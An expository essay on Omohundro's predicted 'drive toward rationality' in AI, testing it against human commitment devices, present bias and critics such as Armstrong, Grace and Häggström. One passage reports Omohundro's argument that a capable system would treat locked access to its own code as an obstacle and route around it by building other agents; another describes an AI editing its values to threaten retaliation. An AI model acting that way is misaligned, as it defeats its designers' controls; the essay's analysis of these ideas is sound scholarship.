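# Human commitment devices and self-improvement as a test of the drive toward rationality

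## The predicted drive toward rationality and the ways people bind themselves

A commitment device is an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalizes their own later choices to keep to a plan. For example, a student might give a friend $200 to keep unless the student finishes her thesis by June. People also attend courses, build habits, take pills and set up institutions to help them act more consistently, but all these efforts have had modest results.

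Those modest results have some theoretical interest because of a prediction the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made in 2008. He argued that any sufficiently capable system that pursues goals will tend to look for its own inconsistencies and remove them, until it behaves like the rational agent of economics textbooks. This tendency is the drive toward rationality. People are capable, they pursue goals, and many of them know they are inconsistent, yet they have not become that agent. Either this counts against the prediction, or it shows only that people are bad at changing themselves, a weakness that AI systems might not share.

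### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro ran a company that was trying to build self-improving software. He set out his argument in several talks and in a conference paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), which defines a "drive" as a tendency that a system will show unless something explicitly counteracts it. The word implies no feelings or urges, so even a chess program can have a drive in this sense.

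Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition applies whether the system uses neural networks or theorem provers. Once such a system is powerful enough, its possible actions include self-modification, which means deliberately changing its own preferences, decision rules or machinery.

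Self-modifications have longer-lasting effects than ordinary actions. Finding a good move helps a chess program in one game, while improving its search algorithm helps it in every later game. A bad change lasts just as long, and one that subtly altered the program's goal would spoil everything it did afterwards. So the system has strong reason to modify itself and equally strong reason to be careful about it, which means modelling itself in detail and clarifying its goals.

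Omohundro suggests that a self-improving system could work on conflicts among its own preferences, a less obvious target than faster algorithms. He imagines an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Chicago and each journey costs $100. It drives to New York, then to Memphis, and then back to Chicago, each time moving to a city it prefers to the one it is in. It ends up where it started, $300 poorer.

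By its own standards, the agent has wasted the $300. This is why the argument is supposed to apply so widely. It only requires the agent to have some goal that the $300 could have served, even if the agent doesn't value rationality for its own sake.

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, calls a fault of this kind a vulnerability, meaning something that uses up resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. Other vulnerabilities arise when the agent has to bet. An agent might, for example, give each horse in a two-horse race a 60 percent chance of winning. It would then pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar, whichever horse wins.

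An agent that maximizes expected utility is safe from all of this. Such an agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible future according to how much the agent wants it, and a probability distribution P, which represents its beliefs. For each action a that it could take, it computes

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s, and it takes the action with the highest total. If arriving on time is worth 10 to a driver and arriving late is worth 0, a road with a 90 percent chance of punctuality has an expected utility of 9, a road with a 70 percent chance has 7, and the driver takes the first. When she sees how the trip went, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence.

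Preferences are coherent when one can describe them as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. The Memphis preferences are not coherent, because they would require U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis), and no three numbers satisfy that.

The expected utility theorem connects vulnerabilities to coherence. Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, with later extensions by Leonard Savage and by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann to cases where the probabilities are a matter of personal judgment. The original versions began from axioms, conditions that any rational person was supposed to accept. Because an AI system with a complicated history has no obligation to accept anybody's axioms, Omohundro restated the theorem in terms of losses. In his version, an agent with none of these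 vulnerabilities must act as if it maximized expected utility. An agent can depart from this pattern, but doing so exposes it to losses.

This reasoning isn't specific to computers. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to the same ideas, also begins with circular preferences and presents expected utility as a way to think about both good human decisions and advanced AI.

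The inference that a system will remove a fault because the fault could harm it is weaker than the theorem itself, and Omohundro qualifies it. He says the system will have an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. A vulnerability that nobody will ever exploit, in a situation that will almost never arise, may not be worth repairing. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) predicts that a sufficiently powerful system will closely approximate the best behaviour possible with its resources, and will come closer as those resources grow. He pictures rational systems as an "attracting surface" toward which self-improving systems of many designs move.

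The theorem also requires that an agent be able to compare any two outcomes. Omohundro's *Foresight Vision Talk* (2007) defends this by arguing that the system may someday have to choose between those two. That is true, but an agent can pick one of two options without having had a settled preference between them. How much confidence the whole argument deserves is disputed even when it is applied only to AI. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong support for the claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, but distinguishes it from the bolder claim that such a design very likely would.

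### Why evolution and markets leave faults in place

Competitors, as well as self-examination, push agents toward rationality. A trader with circular preferences will eventually meet someone who sells him the same three things in rotation, and he will either learn or go broke. Predators exploit the predictable mistakes of their prey, and the prey that make fewer mistakes leave more offspring. Omohundro grants that both economics and evolution make agents more rational, but points out that they put pressure only on the behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting.

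Omohundro's best illustration is a bird from his youth. It mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of the family car for a rival and flew at it, and the reflection flew back. The bird kept this up for hours and returned every day for a month. Omohundro remarks that if its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have outbred the males that fought them. Because there had been no bumpers, this flaw in the bird's preferences had done no harm until it encountered a car.

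He thinks people are like the bird, very rational in situations that came up often in their evolutionary past and much less so in others. A self-improving system would differ because it could search its own design for every vulnerability that might ever matter, including those no rival has found yet. This difference depends on the system being able both to see a fault before anyone exploits it and to reach the part of itself where the fault lies.

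### Inconsistency over time

The faults that people struggle with most involve choices over time and do not look much like a loop among three cities. Time inconsistency means making a plan for a later date and preferring to depart from it when the date comes, despite having learned nothing new in between. A hiker who cancels a trip because of a storm warning is not being inconsistent, since she has learned something that gives her a good reason to change her mind. Institut Louis Bachelier's *Perception risk and long term decision making* describes the inconsistent case as one in which everything the person expected when she made the choice has come true, and she reconsiders it anyway.

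*Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, illustrates preference reversal with two choices. The first is between a ten-minute massage today and an eleven-minute massage tomorrow. The second is between a ten-minute massage on the 30th of the month and an eleven-minute massage on the 31st. Both choices offer one extra minute for one extra day of waiting, so someone who takes the ten minutes today but chooses the eleven minutes at the end of the month has reversed their preference.

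Standard economic theory has no room for this. It values a stream of consumption c₁, c₂, and so on as

Σ δᵗ u(cₜ),

where u measures how good each day's consumption is and δ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that shrinks the value of things by the same proportion for each day of delay. If a massage is worth its length in minutes, then ten minutes on day t has the value 10δᵗ and eleven minutes on the day after has the value 11δᵗ⁺¹. Divide both by δᵗ, and the comparison is between 10 and 11δ, whatever the date. A person who discounts in this way may be patient or impatient, but she gives the same answer for today as for the end of the month.

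Present bias, an extra weight on whatever happens now, breaks the pattern. The standard model of it multiplies all later costs and benefits by a further factor β below 1. Let β be 0.8, and leave δ out for simplicity. Today the person compares 10 with 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so she takes the massage now. For the end of the month, she compares 0.8 × 10 = 8 with 8.8, so she plans to wait for the longer one. But when the 30th arrives, she again compares 10 with 8.8 and takes the shorter one.

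This too is a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense. Suppose that on Monday she pays a dollar to change Wednesday's lunch order from a burger to a salad, and on Wednesday she pays another dollar to change it back. She has spent two dollars to get the burger she would have had anyway. If she foresaw the second change, she could save the money by leaving the order alone, but her Monday and Wednesday wishes would still conflict. Small lapses like this can add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* observes that problematic preferences can prompt a series of decisions that serves a person's large, ongoing concerns very badly, and that those concerns need not be selfish.

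Present bias fits poorly with one part of Omohundro's account. He holds that people behave irrationally only in situations that were rare during their evolution, but choosing between a little food now and more food later is one of the oldest problems animals face. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied preference reversals of this sort for decades, reports that pigeons and rats show them too. Perhaps present bias was never much of a fault, because a hungry animal does well to discount a future it may not live to see. But that explanation doesn't depend on the situation being rare, as Omohundro's does.

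### Ulysses and his successors

The classic response to time inconsistency is in Homer. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and live, but he knows that once he hears it he will want only to join them. So he has his companions tie him to the mast. By removing one of his future options, he gets the outcome he prefers when he makes the plan.

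Economists have collected many arrangements of this type. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, in *Commitment Contracts*, define a commitment device as any arrangement that a person enters into to make it easier to fulfil their own future plans. A general who burns his bridges to convince the enemy that he will not retreat does not meet this definition because, unlike Ulysses, he limits his own options to influence somebody else.

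Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2010), in *Commitment Devices*, divide these arrangements into hard and soft. Soft commitments carry only a psychological penalty, such as the embarrassment of breaking a promise to one's spouse. Hard commitments remove an option, as the rope does, or attach a material penalty to it.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* reports an experiment with 1,248 participants on commitment contracts for gym attendance. The contracts let people impose restrictions or penalties on themselves, with no financial upside, and many participants signed. Such a contract is worthless to somebody with coherent preferences, because she will go to the gym if she wants to exercise, and if something more important comes up she will be glad not to owe a fine. A person would sign only if she expects her later self to skip the gym for reasons she now rejects, or if she has misjudged the contract.

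The other case is a savings account in the Philippines. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* describes a study by the economist Anett John, whose team worked with a bank to offer commitment accounts to low- and middle-income clients. The clients wanted to save for a large expected expense, such as the year's school fees, and set their own targets. The money remained theirs throughout, and the bank was helping them keep to their plan despite their own later wish to spend.

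Ainslie notes that the pigeons and rats in the early experiments learned to use committing devices whose only effect was to forestall their own later changes of preference. The animals presumably did this without reflecting on their own irrationality, so the mere existence of human commitment devices is rather weak evidence that people are under the kind of self-examining pressure that Omohundro describes.

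### Binding and repair

Binding constrains a person's later actions but leaves their conflicting preferences in place. Ulysses, tied to the mast, still wants to steer toward the Sirens. Repair changes the preferences themselves, or the rule by which the person decides. A repaired Ulysses would still find the song lovely, but he would sail past without needing to be tied up.

Most human commitment devices bind people without changing what they want. The gym contract makes staying at home more expensive but doesn't make exercise more attractive. The savings account makes spending harder but leaves the wish to spend untouched. A treatment that took away a craving would be repair, and so would training that changed how somebody weighs tomorrow against today. Some cases fall in between. A person who goes to the gym for three months to avoid a fine may go in the fourth without thinking about it,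 and by then the binding has turned into something closer to repair.

Omohundro does not draw this distinction, but his argument favours repair. In his 2013 restatement, he treats any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement, and he expects the system to improve its own design. A capable system would usually have reason to prefer this to binding itself. A binding takes continuing effort, since somebody has to hold the stakes and check the attendance records. It also covers only the situations that the agent thought of in advance. Ulysses's ropes protect him only from the Sirens, so he needs a new plan at the next island. Binding deals with one temptation at a time, much as natural selection deals with one predator at a time, and it leaves in place the general fault that produced all the temptations.

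The case for repair is not conclusive. The expected utility theorem concerns what an agent does, and an agent that had bound itself against every possible lapse would behave just like a coherent one, whatever its underlying desires. Binding might be the sensible choice for an agent that has few weaknesses and can easily restrain itself. If the drive is real and nothing counteracts it, a capable system that knows about a harmful inconsistency and has a practical way to remove it will not leave it alone.

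Repair raises the question of whose preferences should win, which binding mostly avoids. Omohundro holds that a rational system will protect its utility function because it judges every proposed change by its current values. In his example, a person considering crack cocaine can picture a future self who is addicted and blissful, and reject that future by present standards. But an agent with inconsistent preferences has no single set of standards to apply. Ulysses would accept a change that made him immune to temptation on the morning of the voyage, but refuse it once he heard the song. Omohundro comes close to this point when he says that irrationality in a whole system often results from conflict between parts that are each rational on their own terms. He expects a system to clarify its goals before it modifies itself, but when its parts disagree, clarifying the goals already involves deciding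 between those parts.

He does mention one circumstance in which an AI system might bind itself by changing what it values. The idea came from Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI. A system in a conflict could add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and then show the new function to its opponents as a deterrent. The motive is strategic, so this is closer to the general burning his bridges than to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. But a system that can edit its own preferences doesn't need an external restraint, because it can make itself want to do what it has committed to.

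People have no such access. Omohundro told the Stanford audience that they can make some of the changes they would like to make in themselves, but by no means all. In the Foresight talk, he said that people make systematic mistakes in many situations unless they have had special training, which implies that training can sometimes correct them. In March 2008 he noted that human self-improvement was an $8 billion industry, which he took as a sign that self-improvement is something like a force of nature. But sales measure how much people want to change, and are weak evidence that anybody does. It is also unclear whether the customers were after coherence, since many presumably wanted to be thinner or richer.

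If Omohundro is right, we would expect a creature that feels pressure to be rational, but cannot change most of how its own mind works, to bind itself with ropes and contracts. Others see humans as a counterexample to the drive toward rationality.

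## The argument that people are a counterexample, and the replies

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) raised the objection in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* while looking for the assumptions that five well-known AI forecasts, including Omohundro's, each need. They did not set out to refute him. To test a trend such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, they imagined history going slightly differently and asked whether the trend would have survived. That test doesn't work on a philosophical argument like Omohundro's, so they looked for existing agents that his thesis ought to cover, and chose people.

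Those who treat people as a counterexample readily grant the weak version of the thesis, that an AI system could develop these drives. When a chess computer improves itself, adopts a utility function and gathers resources, each step helps it win at chess, so nothing in its original programming prevents it from taking them. Human beings are a problem only for the strong version, that such a system very likely would develop these drives. Examples of people who lack the drive can show that intelligence and goals aren't enough to make it likely, though they can't show that it never appears.

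### The objection, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. Sufficiently intelligent agents tend to develop the drive toward rationality, whatever their goals.
2. An AI system could have any motivation that a person has, so people should show the drive as well.
3. People do not maximize expected utility, and many make no attempt to become more rational.
4. The strong version therefore needs a further assumption about how AI systems would differ from people.

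Omohundro himself applies his argument to almost every sufficiently powerful system. Extending it from AI systems to people depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. His supporters can't easily reject that thesis. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats it and the prediction of common drives as the two cornerstones of a single theory, which he names after Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

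But the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and people also differ from AI systems in how they are built. The argument moves from "an AI system could want what people want" to "people should behave as that system would", which assumes that what an agent wants is all that determines whether the drive appears. Several of the replies dispute this assumption.

The evidence about people is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the people closest to being maximizers are financial traders, who maximize expected money, but only at work. Some people avoid becoming more rational on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. Others sacrifice cognitive ability for pleasure, and many reject high-powered careers. Omohundro cited people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, so Armstrong and colleagues treat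 the lack of that desire as evidence against it, or as a sign that his idea of self-improvement is too narrow.

Some of these examples are weak. A lawyer who quits to keep bees may prefer beekeeping to money, and a utility function can represent that preference. Cotton thought that learning endangered the soul, so avoiding it was a sensible way to pursue what he wanted most. The person who pays twice to end up with her original lunch order is a better example, because she fails by her own standard.

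The conclusion is only that either superintelligent AI systems would generally have different motivations from a large part of humanity, or ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues think this could well be true, and object only that Omohundro's paper offers no real evidence for it.

### Why an agent might leave its faults alone

The expected utility theorem shows that an incoherent agent is open to losses, but not that it will try to become coherent. Armstrong and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. The simplest is that no agent can calculate the expected utility of every action, so even one that tried would get only part of the benefit.

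A more interesting reason is that becoming a maximizer could endanger the agent's values. Armstrong and colleagues call such agents "totalitarian", because a maximizer will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in something the function includes. A man who decides to become one might list his family, his work, music and keeping his promises, but forget jokes because he has never thought of them as something he values. He would then give up all humour for a trivial improvement in his work, and nothing in his new values would make him object. The danger grows if he keeps improving himself in the same way. Omohundro would answer that a careful agent clarifies its goals before it modifies itself, but an agent that understands itself poorly can't be confident that it has finished doing so.

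Armstrong and colleagues also point out that an agent may be exploitable in theory without being exploited much in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they rarely let someone take their money repeatedly with the same blatant trick. An AI system that could similarly keep its losses small would face little pressure to become fully rational.

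A simple comparison brings these considerations together. Suppose a fault will cost the agent L on each of n occasions, while repairing it costs C and carries a probability q of destroying something worth V. Then repair pays only when

nL > C + qV.

Suppose someone wastes $30 a year on warranties and will do so for another 40 years, losing $1,200 in total. If a course would cure her but takes 100 hours, and she values her time at $20 an hour, the course costs her $2,000 and she should keep buying warranties. A 20-hour course would cost her only $400, so it would be worth taking. But if it also had a 1 percent chance of damaging something she values at $100,000, such as her willingness to trust people, the expected damage would add $1,000 to the cost and the course would no longer be worth taking.

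The case for becoming rational is strongest among competitors who will exploit any weakness they find. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in other settings the members of a group might all agree to give up some rationality for the sake of cohesion. Spouses who don't keep checking whether they could find a better partner might be an example.

Omohundro accepts part of this, since he expects a system to remove its irrationalities only if doing so does not take too many resources. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many resources repair would take and how risky it would be. He expects that an advanced system could fix most of the faults it finds in itself safely and with few resources, but his critics see no reason to assume this.

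### Replies from Omohundro's defenders

Armstrong and colleagues also published their analysis online as *AI prediction case study 5*, and several readers defended Omohundro. One argued that rationality is an instrumental good, something an agent wants for what it brings, so trading some of it for pleasure is no evidence against the drive. Spending money on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show that a person never wanted money. Likewise, a drinker who gives up some mental sharpness for an enjoyable evening may be trading rationality for something he cares about.

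The analogy works for people who have considered the trade and stand by it. It works less well for a drinker who resolves every morning to stop. His morning and evening judgments disagree about whether drinking is worth the loss of consistency, so he isn't trading consistency for something he values more. Another reader thought that trading cognition for pleasure was in any case a reasonable example of not valuing rationality very much.

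Another comment in the same discussion listed constraints that people face but almost no AI system would. People learn slowly, so even a doctorate may cost more in lost earnings than it returns. Their lives are short and their productive years shorter, with intelligence declining by age 40 or 50. They also discount the future at high rates, rarely below 5 percent a year and often above 10 percent. At 10 percent, a gain of $1,000 that arrives in twenty years is worth about $149 today, so a person with that discount rate has little reason to spend years becoming more rational for a benefit two decades away.

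People do live shorter lives and learn more slowly than machines, which makes it harder for them to repair inconsistencies or gives them fewer occasions to benefit from doing so. The appeal to discount rates is weaker. Steady discounting is coherent however steep it is, but some of people's impatience is probably present bias, which is itself an inconsistency. In that case, the reply uses an inconsistency to explain why people fail to correct it.

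Omohundro himself had noticed that people fit his theory badly. In 2007 he called *Homo economicus*, the economists' rational agent, "not a very good model for human behavior" but a much better description of AI systems, because, he argued, a self-improving system understands its own behaviour and can change itself. People can do neither very well, so on this view the prediction does not cover them.

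This reply is hard to reconcile with another of his claims. In the March 2008 lecture, Omohundro argued that engineers could not stop a capable system from improving itself by denying it access to its own code, because it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Even a built-in revulsion at changing its code wouldn't help, since the system could build other agents to do the modified computations for it. People have no access to their own code either, but they have had a long time to find a way around this, and to some extent they have. Ulysses relies on his crew, and the student on the friend who holds her $200, to do what they don't trust themselves to do. But if lack of access excuses people, it should also excuse an AI system whose designers have locked its code, unless that system is much more capable than people are. The argument then depends on how powerful a "sufficiently powerful"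 system has to be, and Omohundro sets no threshold.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* offers a different defence, based on the losses themselves. It retells Omohundro's story of the circular traveller with a taxi passenger, who takes three rides among Californian cities and ends up where she began, $150 poorer. It argues that even an incoherent collection of shifting drives may well recognize at this point that it is wasting money and try to do things differently, since it only needs to see a particular loss as a problem.

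The agent's builders would also notice the same loss. Programmers would not want an AI system to spend their money on circular taxi rides, and a training process that rewards good results would tend to weaken the behaviour. Arbital allows for exceptions. An inconsistency might do no damage, or take too much computation to remove. Training might also make a system very capable without correcting one particular fault, though the fault would last only if the system's own efforts at improvement also failed to correct it.

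The taxi passenger is a persuasive example partly because almost anyone would stop after the third ride. But with present bias, noticing a loss is not always enough to make someone stop. Someone who has abandoned the same resolution every January for ten years has noticed the loss each time, and she may well abandon the resolution again next January. Even a person who does stop doesn't have to change what she wants. The passenger could bind herself with a rule against taking a third taxi without repairing her preferences, and she would still prefer each city to the last.

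### Katja Grace's middle position

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, takes a position between those who expect coherence and those who doubt it. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that incoherent agents have real incentives to become coherent, but that these incentives don't guarantee they will. She describes three ways the incentives might act. An agent may reform itself, its makers or the process that produced it may reform it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors.

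None of these routes works automatically. Grace says the agent or its creator must have the machinery to notice the incoherence, care about it and make changes. Without all three, the agent will stay as it is, however much it loses. For example, a smoker may know that he will regret his next cigarette, and care, but have no way to remove the craving.

She uses people as evidence about the strength of the force, which was evidently too weak to have "whipped" them into coherence in hundreds of thousands of years. She is careful about extending this to AI, because well-designed computers have already done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, and because the strength of the force depends on how hard the machinery is to reform. She also mentions that other pressures may have pushed people away from coherence. Social animals can benefit from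 hypocrisy, and someone who preaches one thing and does another will look incoherent even if the combination serves them well.

This view is more plausible than either extreme, and it fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that appears unless something counteracts it. Its weakness is that a force of unknown strength is compatible with almost any amount of incoherence. But if Grace is right, agents should still become more coherent when they get better at noticing their faults or acquire better means of correcting them.

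### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to reform

Grace questions an assumption everyone so far has shared, that an incoherent agent which understood its situation would want to change. She doubts that a genuinely incoherent agent should, by its own standards, necessarily want to reform, and she suspects that there may be no well-defined right way for it to do so.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It starts with $2, trades it for an apple, and then trades the apple for $1. An observer would say that it has lost a dollar. But the agent was content with both trades, and its indifference implies that $1 is as good as $2. Its standards therefore conflict over whether it has lost anything. It has to use those same standards to decide whether to reform, and they can support becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.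 This is similar to believing a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows in ordinary logic.

Real people don't think all outcomes are equally good merely because a few of their preferences clash, and Grace guesses that incoherent creatures often do want to reform. Arbital's version of the argument likewise explicitly assumes that the taxi passenger has a coherent preference for money alongside her incoherent preferences about cities. She needs that preference to judge the others, and Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago needs a similar one.

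People whose preferences conflict over time don't always have a constant standard for resolving the conflict. Ulysses, for example, has different standards before and after he hears the Sirens. Grace suggests that an agent that reforms will usually end up much as it was, only less conflicted. If it used to value a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it might settle on twelve. That compromise is sensible for an exchange rate, but there may be no similar one between finishing a thesis and never finishing it.

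The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises a deeper version of this difficulty. He lists "the messy case of human motivations" among four challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom theory, along with self-referential contradictions, an argument from physics and the possibility of objective moral truths. He considers all four far from conclusive but thinks they call for caution about the theory's predictions.

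Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains how people differ from the machines in the theory. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips will nearly always keep that goal, because it judges any new goal by the number of paperclips that would result. People change their aims much more freely, which Häggström takes as a symptom of confusion rather than of superior intelligence. In his view, they lack clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out one aim after another, and other people can easily influence them. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent to the machine's dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

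If Häggström is right, people may fail to become coherent because they lack definite goals. They would then not be a counterexample to the theory, since it would apply only to agents with clear final goals. But this would also make the theory much narrower, because anyone using it to predict what an AI system will do would first have to show that the system has such goals. The addict also shows that a person can be consistent without living well, so someone might reasonably hesitate to become more consistent.

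### Four explanations of limited human success

Neither Omohundro nor his critics distinguish between the possible reasons people have had so little success at correcting themselves. There are at least four, and they have different implications for AI. They are ways of organizing the evidence, not established causes, and more than one may apply to the same person.

The inability explanation is that people stay inconsistent because they lack good tools for changing themselves. The unawareness explanation is that they underestimate how inconsistent they will be. The low-payoff explanation is that correcting the inconsistency is more trouble than living with it. The unwillingness explanation is that people do not want to be made coherent, or that no single part of them represents the whole person.

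Each leads to different expectations about what happens when circumstances change:

| Explanation | Tools improve | Awareness rises | Stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | People adopt the tools and become lastingly more consistent | People look for tools but lapse as before | People try harder, with little more success |
| Unawareness | People leave the tools unused | People want tools more and lapse less | Little changes until losses teach people about themselves |
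| Low payoff | People adopt the tools if they are cheap enough | Little changes | People correct the faults that have become costly |
| Unwillingness | People refuse or abandon the strongest tools | People stand by choices they know are inconsistent | People protect particular plans but keep the underlying conflict |

A woman who pays for a gym membership but seldom goes may be unable, rather than unwilling, to change her preferences. If so, she would gladly take a safe pill that made her weigh next year's health properly against this evening's comfort. Her failure to go would then be weak evidence about an AI system that can rewrite its own preferences, and stronger evidence about one that can't. Whether AI systems will have this ability depends partly on their designers.

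Perhaps, though, each week she sincerely expects to go the following week. She would then see no need for the pill, however good it was. This explanation applies to an AI system only if the system also predicts its own behaviour badly. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to model themselves in detail, which would remove the problem, but this is a prediction about their abilities and needs its own evidence.

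She may also know exactly how often she will go and not mind much, since the membership is cheap and her health is fine. Omohundro can accept this case, because he never predicted that a system would spend more resources on a repair than the repair was worth. The same explanation could apply to AI, but a repair might be more worthwhile there. A system with many copies would repeat a small mistake far more often than one person could, while its designers might need to make the repair only once.

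The unwillingness explanation is the most damaging to the idea of a drive toward rationality. On this account, the woman's wish to stay on the sofa is as much hers as her wish to be fit, and she would refuse the pill because it would strengthen one wish before she had decided between them. Better technology wouldn't help, because the difficulty is deciding how to use it. An AI system whose preferences conflicted in the same way could have complete access to its own code and still have no settled reason to edit it.

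These explanations are hard to tell apart by observing people in one situation. If few people sign a commitment contract for gym attendance, the contract may not work well, people may think they don't need it, the fine may outweigh the benefit of exercising, or they may want to remain free to stay at home. Studies are more informative when they change one of these factors and hold the others steady. If people learned to predict their own lapses accurately and then signed up in large numbers, that would suggest they had been unaware of their need for a contract. If they learned this and still declined a contract that demonstrably worked and was little trouble, it would be more likely that they were unwilling to be bound.

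### What could count against the drive

The inability explanation is attractive to anyone who wants to defend Omohundro, but it is easy to abuse. A defender can say that people who fail to become coherent lacked the tools, and that those who had a tool and didn't use it lacked a good enough one. Unless the defender has to specify what a good enough tool would be, no human evidence can count against the thesis.

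The thesis also becomes untestable if it allows any utility function, because every sequence of behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace discusses Alex, a creature that only twitches on the ground. We can describe Alex as coherent by supposing that it wants exactly those twitches in that order. Armstrong and colleagues likewise note that calling an agent an expected utility maximizer is uninformative unless one says something about what it wants.

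Grace replies that coherence depends on both an agent's behaviour and what goes on inside it. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a conversation. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither partner will let the car move. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve. She also describes an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and then saves a dollar by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. This can't be explained by saying that the program simply enjoys agreeing to things if its internal workings show that it was trying to get a good membership and save money.

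A test of the drive therefore needs independent evidence of what the agent wants. For people, this evidence can come from the plans they make, what they later say about their choices, and how much they will pay to restrict themselves.

The clearest counterexample would be an agent that knows about an inconsistency, expects it to do more harm than repairing it would, has access to a repair that works, and still leaves the inconsistency in place. Investigators can check each condition separately. For example, they can compare people's predictions of their own lapses with what happens, and test whether a tool works in a controlled trial before asking who wants it. The harm from a repair should include any risk to the person's other values. But a defender of the drive toward rationality who cites such a risk, or some other counteracting force, needs evidence for it beyond the person's refusal.

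One person who stayed incoherent wouldn't settle the matter, because the drive is a tendency, but a pattern across many people would be more serious. If people with accurate self-knowledge and effective tools were no more coherent than people without them, inability and unawareness could not be the main explanations for incoherence. If raising the stakes also made no difference, low payoff would be a doubtful explanation too. Defenders of the strong version of the thesis would then need some reason to think that AI systems would not share the remaining cause.

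Arbital proposes a test for very capable AI systems. It predicts that people will be unable to foresee the large coherence mistakes such a system will make, because the system could also find and remove any fault that people can easily spot. If an advanced system could modify itself but kept making a damaging mistake that people had predicted, that would be evidence against the drive toward rationality. A harmless inconsistency would not count as evidence, nor would one that took enormous computation to remove.

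Armstrong and colleagues also suggest, more charitably, that Omohundro may be describing a simplified agent, much as supply and demand curves describe simplified buyers and sellers. Designers could then use his account as a baseline and explain why a particular AI system would depart from it. Human inconsistency alone would no longer refute the theory. But if the simplification leaves out only imperfect self-knowledge and the difficulty of reform, people should become more like the simplified agent as their self-knowledge improves and reform gets easier.

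## What formal models predict for an agent that knows it is inconsistent

An agent that can't remove its own time inconsistency can still plan around it. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) describes two ways. The agent can precommit, as Ulysses did, or it can give up the plan it likes best and choose the best plan it will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning.

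Strotz proved that a person will revise her plans merely because time has passed unless she discounts the future at a constant rate, as in the standard model. He saw no reason to expect people to discount this way naturally.

Consistent planning makes behaviour orderly, but it can lead an agent to give up an option it prefers. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of a worker who would like to watch one episode of a television show during her coffee break. She would rather watch none than two, because two would leave her work unfinished, but after the first she will want the second. A consistent planner foresees this and leaves the television off, even though at every moment she would rather watch one episode than none. She never breaks a plan, so an observer would see no inconsistency. An agent can therefore make its behaviour consistent just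 by aiming for less, while its preferences still conflict.

If the worker could make the screen go dark after one episode, she would get what she wanted. Strotz thought people were often willing to pay for arrangements like this. He took his own annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. He was puzzled that people don't precommit more often. His explanation was that they don't know what they will want later or what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

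Strotz also suggested that people owe much of their consistency to upbringing. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to discount the future at a constant rate. In some people, this training repairs the inconsistency by changing their tastes, so they no longer need precommitment. Others learn to act consistently without this repair, and they occasionally lapse into a binge or a spending spree. Strotz had no data on how common either outcome is.

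### How much the agent knows about its own bias

O’Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, review the β and δ model of present bias, which economists now generally use. Written out in full, the value that a person puts on her present and future at time t is

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …),

where u is how good each period is. Without present bias, β is 1.

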